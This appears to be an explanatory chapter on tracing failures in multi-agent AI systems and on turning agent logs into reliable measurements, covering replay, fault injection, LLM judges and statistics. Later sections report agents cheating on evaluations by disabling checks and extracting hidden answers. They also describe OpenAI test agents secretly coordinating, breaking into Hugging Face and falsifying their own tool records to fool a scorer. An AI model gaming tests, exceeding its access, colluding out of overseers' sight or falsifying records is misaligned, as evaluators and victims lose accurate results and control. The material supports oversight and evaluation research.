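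Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building such systems, labelled the failures. They worked independently at first, then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and then checked one another's labels. Agreement in the first round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among the annotators in that round, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labelled.

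The researchers tested the three reading methods from Who&When and added two automated investigators. One can list all the outputs, open the full input and output of any step, and submit an answer when ready. The other can also replay part of the run. GPT-4o did the reading in the main tests and was given the correct answer to each task or, for software repairs, the test results.

They then removed records and repeated the test with two of the methods:

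| Records available | Agent, reading all at once | Step, reading all at once | Agent, investigator | Step, investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| Metadata removed | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| Inputs removed | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Both removed | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

With full traces, the investigator's accuracy in finding the step rose from 0.17 to 0.30, a gain of 13 percentage points, or about 29 more runs out of 220. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 76%, is the relative increase. Accuracy in finding the agent rose from 0.54 to 0.66, a gain of 12 points and a relative increase of 22%. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step depends more on complete records than finding the agent does, although the two gains are almost equal in percentage points.

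The table also suggests that inputs and metadata are more useful together. Adding metadata to outputs raises the investigator's step accuracy by 2 points and adding inputs raises it by 6, but adding both raises it by 13. Reading everything at once gives similar gains of 2, 5 and 12 points. One plausible reason is that an investigator needs to know both what an agent read and what its job was. Both methods used the same runs and the same model, so the two sets of results amount to only one test.

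The experiment is good evidence for saving inputs and metadata, but it doesn't measure how much a ledger or a record of tool calls would add. Tool logs stayed in all four conditions because the benchmark stores them with the outputs. The experiment also didn't test messages, persistent memory, environment state or written reasoning separately.

Even with full records, the investigator named the wrong step in about 70% of runs. Its step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when it was not given the correct answer to the task, which a live service seldom has. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for the third of failures with the earliest errors and 52% for the third with the latest, probably because a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until many steps later.

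### Replay with one change

An investigator can test whether the missing refund call caused the second payment by replaying step 5 with only that call restored to the input. If the agent makes the second payment less often than in unchanged replays, the omission contributed to the failure.

If the unchanged system avoids the second payment in 30% of replays, a change with no effect will appear to fix the problem 30% of the time, so one replay proves little. Let p₀ be the share of unchanged replays that pay twice and p₁ the share of altered replays that do. The effect of the change is p₀ − p₁, and with *n* replays of each kind its standard error, a measure of chance variation, is

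SE = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ]

When both rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference between them is about 22 percentage points with ten replays of each kind and about 7 with a hundred. Fewer replays are enough to detect a large effect. If a double payment occurs in seven of ten unchanged replays but only one of ten altered replays, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 1% of the time.

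A changed environment can also make the comparison unreliable. By the time of the replay, the real ledger contains both refunds, so an agent that looks up the order will see $160 in refunds. The investigator could give the agent recorded tool results instead, but the log contains results only for requests the original agents made. It has no result to return if the altered agent checks the ledger, which the original agent never did. A simulated payment service, reset to show one refund of $80, avoids both problems.

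The replay method in TraceElephant makes a more limited test:

1. The investigator proposes up to three suspected steps, each with a reason and the output it would expect without the error.
2. The software replays the run up to a suspected step and alters that step's input to steer the agent away from the error.
3. The investigator checks whether the next three steps match the expected output or repeat the original problem.

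Chen and colleagues stop each replay before the run finishes, for two reasons. They found that many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step might not save the task, and longer replays pick up more random variation. Their method therefore tests whether behaviour improves shortly after the altered input, while both definitions of the decisive step depend on whether the whole run fails. The altered input also contains guidance, which might help an agent overcome an error that began elsewhere. They describe no replays with the original input for comparison.

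Replay added only three percentage points to step accuracy overall and less than one point to agent accuracy. The largest gain in step accuracy was for SWE-Agent, from 29.6% to 34.1%, a difference of two runs out of 44.

More reruns may help in some systems. A method called FAMAS runs a failed task many times and analyzes the logs statistically to find the source of the failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) lists FAMAS's published step accuracy on Who&When as 41.4% for Magentic-One but only 23.8% for the generated systems, with the correct answers supplied. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce several methods that had no public code, including FAMAS, and couldn't match the published figures.

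### Fault injection

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about causes by deliberately breaking one part of a run, a method called fault injection. They can then give investigators different sets of records and see which sets let them find the fault.

The August 2026 tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can insert faults into three kinds of operation:

| Operation | Faults the tool can insert |
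|---|---|
| Message between agents | Delay it, drop it or cut it short |
| Tool call | Delay it, report a timeout or a missing tool, or return a malformed result |
| Model call | Delay it, report a timeout, network error or usage limit, or return a malformed response |

A rule selects which operation to make faulty, using details such as the acting agent, the recipient or the phase of the work. The faulty operation keeps its usual place in the trace, so researchers can compare it with the same operation in a normal run. Anyone who uses these traces to test an investigator has to remove the tool's fault labels first, because they identify the fault.

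An inserted timeout reproduces the double refund only if it occurs after the provider has paid. If it occurs before the request reaches the provider, the second call makes the only payment, and the run succeeds.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only one-second delays and measured how much longer the runs took. Their study shows that the tool can create controlled faults and record their effects, but it does not show which records help an investigator find the faults.

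Even when researchers know where a fault is, they can't assume it caused the failure. Suppose 40% of normal runs and 80% of runs with a fault end in failure. Up to half of the failures in the runs with a fault might have happened without it. Researchers therefore need repeated normal runs, just as they need unchanged replays in a causal test.

Seyedghorban and colleagues describe two projects, AEGIS and AgenTracer, that insert errors to produce labelled failures for training and testing, so experts do not have to spend hours reading each batch of logs. The risk is that a program trained on these failures learns to recognise inserted errors, which may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own.

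### Better readers and better-organised logs

Several methods from 2026 improved attribution without adding new kinds of record. Bakish and colleagues reasoned that engineers seldom read a raw log from start to finish, and tested whether a model would also do better with an organised one. They used Who&When without the correct answers and gave Claude Opus 5 the logs in different forms. On the generated systems, its step accuracy was:

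| Form of the log | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% |
| Consecutive steps by the same agent grouped together | 48.8% |
| Groups with summaries and links that show how errors passed between them | 52.0% |
| A graph that a model builds for each run and a second agent explores, checking the original log as it goes | 55.2% |

The last method got 11 more of the 125 runs right than reading the raw log did. Grouping alone had a much larger effect on the older Claude Sonnet 4, raising its accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%, although it added no information to the log. Some evidence that seems to be missing from a log may therefore be present but unused.

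The choice of model made an even larger difference. In 2025, GPT-4o read the same raw logs all at once, also without the correct answers, and its step accuracy was 13.5% on the generated systems and 3.5% on Magentic-One. Opus 5 reached 46.4% and 22.4%. Some of this improvement could come from training data, because Who&When's labels are public. But the 33-point gain on the generated systems is far larger than the 13 points that GPT-4o gained from inputs and metadata in TraceElephant.

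This makes it hard to know how much the TraceElephant result applies to newer models. A stronger model might infer a missing input from later outputs, which would make the input less useful, or it might use the input better than GPT-4o did. Bakish and colleagues expect that inputs and tool logs would help their method, but they couldn't test this because Who&When doesn't include each step's input.

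Other researchers improved results by selecting evidence or training a specialised model. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated details, such as numbers and identifiers, back through the log. A model then reads the selected steps and a short overview of the whole run. In each test, this was more accurate than the best of ten other methods and used 66–90% fewer tokens. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns each step into a list of numbers and trains a small neural network to score it. On the generated systems, the method takes 0.61 seconds per run, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method that relies on a language model's reasoning.

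*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy among these studies. Its trained model combines each step with the surrounding steps and the role and past actions of the agent that took it. The model found the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 54.3% and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test used TracerTraj, a collection of automatically labelled failures, so the result may not hold for naturally occurring failures.

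| Method | Benchmark | Records used | Correct answer supplied? | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | TraceElephant | Inputs, outputs, tool logs, metadata and reruns | Yes | 33.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, generated systems | Outputs and agents' standing instructions | No | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | Outputs | No | 29.3%, equal to two earlier methods |
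| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | Task, text of each step and agents' roles | No | 63.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When and LongRCA, a set of 1,140 longer runs | Reasoning, actions and tool results | Only for Who&When | 1.84–3.26 points above the best of ten other methods |
| Zhu and colleagues | Who&When | Text of each step and agents' names | No | 4.76% and 10.35% above the strongest alternative, on generated systems and Magentic-One respectively |

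These figures come from different runs, labels and models, so they can't be ranked against each other. For example, the lower figure for full traces (33.3%) than for outputs (55.2%) does not show that inputs are unhelpful. Only the comparisons within TraceElephant change the records while keeping the runs and the reader the same.

### Several defensible causes

All these accuracy figures assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with three hired experts, who examined 289 runs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Each expert independently judged every step, explained any failure and wrote what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one.

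Experts can disagree because they differ on how the work should have gone. One expert might expect a team to search the web first and blame the agent that started writing code. Another might accept the decision to write code and blame a later mistake in it. Some of the disagreement may also arise because some experts were stricter than others, since they could blame any number of steps and didn't have to choose a decisive one.

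Therefore, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts blamed them and compare that ranking with a model's ranking over three attempts. A perfect match scores 1, and steps that more experts blamed count for more. On the Magentic-One runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On the generated systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and random guessing scored 0.31.

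The researchers conclude that language models seemed poor at attributing failures only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. Their results support broader scoring, but they also used new labels and newer models than GPT-4o. Opus 5 scored 46.4% on Who&When's raw logs, which shows that a newer model can do much better even when only one answer counts.

A group of different models also matched the experts' range of views better than repeated attempts by one model. One attempt each by GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50 on Magentic-One, while three attempts by the best single model scored 0.44. For the refund run, such a group might name both the planner's request at step 4 and the payments agent's call at step 5. An investigator could then replay the run twice, fixing one step each time, and might find that either fix prevents the second payment.

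## Turning logs into measurements

An investigator who has found the cause of one double refund still doesn't know how often double refunds occur, or whether a change to the system has made them rarer. To find out, they have to turn many logs into a number, and that number depends on how they read and count the logs.

### Scores that depend on reading the log

METR (2026) reported three very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of test runs. The aim was to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The score depended on how the evaluators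 counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures how well the model can exploit the test. Discarding it is fair only if cheating runs are otherwise like the rest, and in this case discarding them left no data for several long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust, and adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

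Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and searched some of the transcripts with Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour that a researcher describes. One of their scaffolds, the official τ-bench agent, gives the model worked examples before each task, and the search showed that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself. The researchers would not have found this leak from the accuracy figures alone. They excluded all results from these runs, which had cost about $1,000.

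Transcripts also helped explain failures. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle in the test setup, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package, in 40–56% of failed runs. The highest figure, 56%, came from AssistantBench, where only 2% of successful runs had such an obstacle. But much of that gap follows from the definition of an obstacle, because the judge flagged only runs that ended without a final answer.

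Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe a search for cheating in old transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They give these shares of logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
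| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix, for example by disabling a check | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, in CAISI's internal version | Crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

People checked every case of successful cheating, so there should be few false alarms, but the search may have missed some cases. The averages also don't show differences between models. CAISI found all five disabled-check cases in runs by o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1%. In CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. The scoring program kept checking whether the server showed the required effect, but not how the agent had caused it, so GPT-4o could pass by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding.

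Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct. These guesses don't affect a measure of skill, but they matter when measuring how often an agent breaks rules.

An evaluator also has to decide which behaviour breaks the rules. In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent found the correct answer online, but in at least two of them it didn't use the answer. CAISI's earlier instructions for Cybench failed to forbid looking up answers. Its CVE-Bench instructions were too strict, banning agents from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, even though the evaluators considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating the exact rules in the prompt, discarding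 runs that break them if violations are rare, and automatically failing those runs if violations are common.

### Seven steps from logs to a result

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering work would let a model solve more tasks. Reading transcripts can help with that question, but a few striking transcripts are not a measurement. Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step method, which they illustrate with the hacking evaluation in which some agents refused to continue:

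1. **Purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended.
2. **Database.** They removed incomplete runs, put the records in a common format and built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. **Reading by hand.** They read a sample. Useful transcripts to include are failures on easy tasks, successes with suspiciously few steps, and runs that almost reached a limit on length.
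4. **A precise question.** "Did the evaluation work?" became "Are task failures due to refusals?", along with a list of signs of refusal.
5. **A scanner.** A scanner is any automatic method for finding a pattern in logs. Theirs sorted transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal.
6. **Validation.** They compared the scanner's answers with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. It assigned the right group in 99.0% of cases.
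7. **Statistics.** They counted refusals for each model. The same data could also be used to test whether refusals predict failure, with allowance for the difficulty of each task.

The order matters because a scanner can count only what its designer thought to define. While checking the labels, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed a challenge was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal. They then tested the revised scanner on the same labelled set that had prompted the revision. A new labelled set would have been a fairer test, since a definition usually fits the examples used to improve it.

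Researchers can't use the sample from step 3 to estimate rates. If they deliberately read mostly failed runs, refusals will be more common in the sample than in the database. Removing incomplete runs at step 2 can also distort a result if the runs that crashed were mostly on hard tasks.

### When string matching is enough

A scanner can be a simple search for fixed text. This works well when software produced the text, because the wording hardly varies. A program can find every "command not found" error and list the missing commands, and it does this the same way each time it runs. In the refund system, a program could count successful refund calls for each order without using a language model.

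Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but models refused in many ways, and some clear refusals contained none of these words. A search for "sorry" could also flag an agent that apologised for a typing error. An LLM judge is more suitable when the pattern depends on meaning or on several steps together, such as whether the planner ignored a warning from the payments agent.

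| What to find in the refund system's logs | Suitable scanner |
|---|---|
| Refund calls that timed out | String matching on the status field |
| Two refunds on the same order | A program that groups calls by order number |
| A planner that repeats a request without asking what happened to the first | An LLM judge, given the messages and the order of events |
| A final report that misstates the amount refunded | An LLM judge to extract the amount, then a program to compare it with the ledger |

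A judge needs clear instructions. In the refusal study, judges sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining each category, giving examples of what does and doesn't belong in it, and asking the judge to cite the passage that supports its answer. They also recommend splitting long transcripts, because judges can miss details in the middle.

CAISI first used deliberately over-inclusive judges, which might flag every internet search, and then had people remove the false alarms. The judges had difficulty inferring whether a run had succeeded, so the evaluators gave them the outcome. The evaluators also supplied each task's intended solution, which made the judges much better at recognising unintended ones.

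To check whether an agent had found its test data online, *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave a judge the agent's files, its full trace, the correct answers and a separate log of every web request the agent had made. With these records, the judge could look for downloads that the agent never mentioned in its messages.

### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge's counts, researchers should compare its verdicts with human labels, ideally from people who haven't seen those verdicts. The judge's sensitivity, or true positive rate, is the share of faulty runs it flags, and its specificity, or true negative rate, is the share of sound runs it clears. Precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is easier to measure because people only have to read the flagged runs.

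Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, because looking for missed cases in long transcripts takes much more work. They checked 31 to 49 flagged runs for each of three of their scanners and found precision of 87%, 94% and 100%. These are good results, but they don't measure how many cases the scanners missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of live customer-transaction agents detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns people had identified.

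Agreement between judges can't replace this check. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed well on one question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but two models can miss the same things.

To estimate a judge's sensitivity, people have to read some of the runs it cleared and adjust for the fraction they read. Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 runs, and people who read all 120 find that 75 are faulty. They also read 88 of the 880 cleared runs, one in ten, and find two faulty ones. Each of those two represents about ten missed cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 75/95, or 79%. Dividing 75 by 77 would ignore the sampling and give 97%. The 79% estimate is still uncertain because it relies on only two missed cases.

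### Correcting for a judge's errors

Once researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its counts on later runs that nobody has labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If π is the true rate of faulty runs, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the judge should flag a share

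p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

The first term covers faulty runs that the judge catches, and the second covers false alarms. Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95 and 12% of runs flagged, the true rate is

π = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

In 1,000 runs, about 93 would be faulty, and the judge would catch 75 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 907 sound runs, bringing the total flagged to 120. So the raw figure of 12% is too high, even though the judge misses a fifth of the faulty runs. This judge overstates true fault rates below 20% and understates those above 20%.

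The corrected figure is still uncertain, because the error rates come from a limited number of human labels. If people had labelled 100 faulty and 100 sound runs to measure those rates, the method of Lee and colleagues would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 15% for 1,000 new runs. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, since most runs are sound and a small change in that rate affects many of them. Labelling 400 sound runs instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 13%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how many more runs of each kind to label.

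The correction fails when the judge flags too few runs. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of runs even if none are faulty. If it flags only 3%, the formula gives a negative fault rate, which means that the assumed specificity is wrong for these runs or that the judge flagged fewer by chance.

It also breaks down when the judge is weak or its error rates change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the formula:

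J = Se + Sp − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a coin flip has 0. When Fiedler had the model Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison of these two models, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models made the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that clearly favored it.

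The same could happen when comparing a single agent with a team, because a judge may miss more faults in the team's longer trace. Researchers would need human labels from both systems to find out. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values, before relying on a corrected comparison.

### Ten transcripts from one run

Most formulas for uncertainty assume that observations are independent. Transcripts from agents in the same run are not independent, because the agents share a task and respond to one another's messages. If the lookup agent reports the wrong price, the planner and the payments agent may both use it, so one error appears in three transcripts.

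The within-run correlation, ρ, measures how alike the transcripts from one run are. It is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if they all give the same result. With *m* agents in each run, the number of independent transcripts that would carry the same information is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Fifty runs of ten agents produce 500 transcripts. If the correlation between transcripts from the same run (ρ) is 0.3, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 135. If 20% of the transcripts contain an error, the standard error of that rate is about 3.4 percentage points, whereas treating all 500 as independent would give 1.8. Differences that look reliable with the smaller figure may be due to chance.

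Adding agents to each run doesn't help much. With ρ at 0.3, fifty runs can't carry more information than about 167 independent transcripts, however many agents take part. A hundred runs of five agents produce 500 transcripts, which carry about as much information as 227 independent ones.

A researcher can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs:

1. Draw 50 runs at random from the original 50, with some runs drawn more than once and others left out.
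2. Keep all ten transcripts from each run drawn, and calculate the error rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this approach for a different kind of group, reviewers of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewer comments made similar points. The researchers resampled all the comments on a paper together because those comments are related. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they also varied the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70 similar pairs correctly identified) and specificity (91 of 94 dissimilar pairs), so the final interval included uncertainty about the judge's errors.

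Runs can also be related to one another. The hacking evaluation's 400 attempts covered only 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each. A researcher who wants to predict performance on new challenges should resample challenges and keep the ten attempts at each one together.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a company examines 300 independent runs and finds no double refunds. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is *r*, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is (1 − r)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

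r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If a test produces no double refunds, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. After 300 runs without one, the limit is about 1%, so a company that handles 10,000 refund requests a day could still have up to about 100 double refunds a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a double refund.

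This calculation assumes that the search would have found any double refund. That is reasonable if a program reads the payment ledger, but less so if a judge reads transcripts. The limit rises from 1.0% to about 1.2% if the search has a sensitivity of 0.80, and to about 5% if the sensitivity is 0.20. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, no limit can be calculated. *Catching One in Five* likewise notes that its judge flagged nothing in one batch, and that this result alone gave no upper limit on the true failure rate.

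The 300 runs must also be separate. If the company has 300 transcripts from 30 runs with ten agents each, and a double refund affects a whole run, it has only 30 chances to observe one. The limit is then about 10%.

When faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If one run in 1,000 contains a serious fault, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 will raise about 50 false alarms for every real fault. The judge can still reduce the number of runs people read from 1,000 to about 51, but they have to check each flag before counting it as a fault.

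### A pattern in deployment logs is not yet an effect

Deployment logs contain many more runs than a test, so they can give precise rates. They are much less reliable for finding out what caused a difference in those rates, because nobody assigned the tasks at random.

Suppose a company has a single agent and a team of three, and a dispatcher sends most of the hard refund cases to the team. With invented numbers, the log might contain these successes:

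| Type of case | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 of 900 (90%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |
| Hard | 50 of 100 (50%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 632 of 1,000 (63%) |

The team does better on both kinds of case but looks 23 percentage points worse overall, so a manager who saw only the last row might stop using the team. This is confounding, which happens when a third factor, here the difficulty of the case, affects both the choice of system and the outcome.

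Message counts are confounded in the same way. Hard cases tend to need more messages and to fail more often, so failed runs will contain more messages even if every message helps. A rule that limits each team to ten messages could then make the results worse.

Comparing cases of equal difficulty helps if the log records difficulty. But a dispatcher may also choose the team because a customer sounds angry, and later analysis cannot correct for that if nobody records it. The number of messages is a risky measure of difficulty because the choice of a team also affects how many messages there are.

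Changes over time are another source of confounding. If the double-refund rate falls after a company rewords the planner's instructions in January, the cause may be that the holiday returns have ended, that users have learned to write clearer requests, or that the most dissatisfied users have left. The model can also change. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI replaced the version of DeepSeek R1 it offered without changing the service's name.

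Confounding can affect benchmark logs as well, because agents choose their own actions. On AssistantBench, agents that checked their results against another source succeeded in 77% of runs, compared with 55% for those that didn't. Checking may have helped, but easier tasks may also have left agents more time to check. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that establishing causes would require replays, which they couldn't afford at that scale.

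### What random assignment adds

A company can remove much of this uncertainty by randomly assigning each request to the single agent or the team. The dispatching software makes the assignment when the request arrives and records it before the run starts. Hard cases, angry customers and busy days are then divided about equally between the two, as are any differences nobody thought to record.

If half the cases are easy and half are hard, the success rates in the table average 70% for the single agent and 76% for the team. With 1,000 cases each, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a six-point gain.

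The company should compare cases by the system to which they were originally assigned. If the single agent passes its hardest cases to the team and the analyst counts them as team cases, the groups are no longer comparable. The two systems also need separate persistent memories, or lessons that the team stores could change how the single agent behaves.

The company can vary smaller parts of the system in the same way. It could tell the payments agent to check the ledger in a random half of cases, or set a random limit on messages. It shouldn't remove a working safeguard from real payments just to measure its value, but it can run that comparison in a simulation.

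Random assignment doesn't correct measurement errors. If an LLM judge misses more faults in the team's longer traces, the team will look better than it is. The company could instead count double refunds from the ledger and have people label a sample from each group for faults the ledger doesn't record.

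## Missing, altered and discarded records

A count of double refunds is only as accurate as the ledger and logs behind it. Software can crash before it saves a record, and an agent with enough access can change one. Companies also discard records to save money or protect their customers. In each case, the remaining log may look complete.

In the best-documented example, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The outside investigators had far more records than most evaluators get, but could not answer some basic questions.

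### Two sources on one incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

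METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

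The size of the first source took work to establish because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the copy had 1.2 million entries. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic about seventeenfold.

The sources were most useful together. The board had the text of a message and a name its author had made up. METR could find the same message in a transcript and learn which agent wrote it, what that agent was trying to do, and which other agents read it.

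### How the dataset grew

The investigators did not receive all this at once:

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators concluded about them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first, then about 200 more transcripts and the full copy of the board | Too little was known about how OpenAI had chosen the records to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | They covered only a minority of the agents' activity |
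| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set | They covered the vast majority of it |

METR reached the second conclusion by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

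Those early transcripts weren't a random 30% either, because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Any estimate from them of how many agents joined the attack would probably have been too high. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for the message board's name, which selected agents that had used the board, regardless of what they did next.

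METR then repeated the test. Of 100 random messages, it traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to an agent but not to a specific action. It found no author for the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

With a sample of 100, one untraced message is compatible with outside agents having written up to about 4.7% of all messages, and 93 traced actions are compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%. The test and the transcripts also both start from the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board would be missing from both and would not lower the match rate.

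The extra records changed the findings as well as the coverage. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some tool records. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, told The Indian Express that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days.

### What stayed missing

Most of the transcripts still had small gaps. When an agent's container reset, the agent lost its memory of recent work and the transcript lost its record of the same work, but messages sent during that time stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about messages it had evidently written but did not remember. METR estimates that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts stopped early.

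The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions in between evenly. To check the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times and predicted them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so this check is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches with few of them, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. Estimated times from those stretches may not reliably show which of two agents acted first.

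OpenAI estimated that the copied part of Artifactory held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through that program. METR's understanding was consistent with this, though it did not check carefully. Agents also communicated by passing files through outside services.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that drove most of the attack, so METR could not question it or replay any of its steps. The transcripts contain the reasons agents gave for joining the attack, but nobody outside OpenAI could test whether changing the instructions would have stopped them.

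OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, one day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that ran it. Before then, METR had seen agents try to delete messages and fail. METR had no transcripts from 19 July and can't rule out changes to the board, though it thinks them unlikely.

### Falsified tool records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain a tool record that an agent had falsified, so that the command or its result differs from what happened. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because METR's automatic search missed at least one case that METR knew about from other evidence. METR can't rule out subtler falsification, but it would expect to have seen some moderately skilled attempts if an agent had managed it.

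The agents wanted to alter their transcripts because they believed the scoring program would read them and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering, and in the cases METR saw, they meant to fool the scoring program, not a person. Evaluators who score agents by their transcripts should expect some agents to realize this and treat the transcript as something they can change to get a better score.

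The agents showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning. In METR's examples, the false tool record appears right next to reasoning in which the agent openly discusses the test it is about to run. An investigator with only the tool records would have been less likely to notice the falsification.

### Credulous analysts

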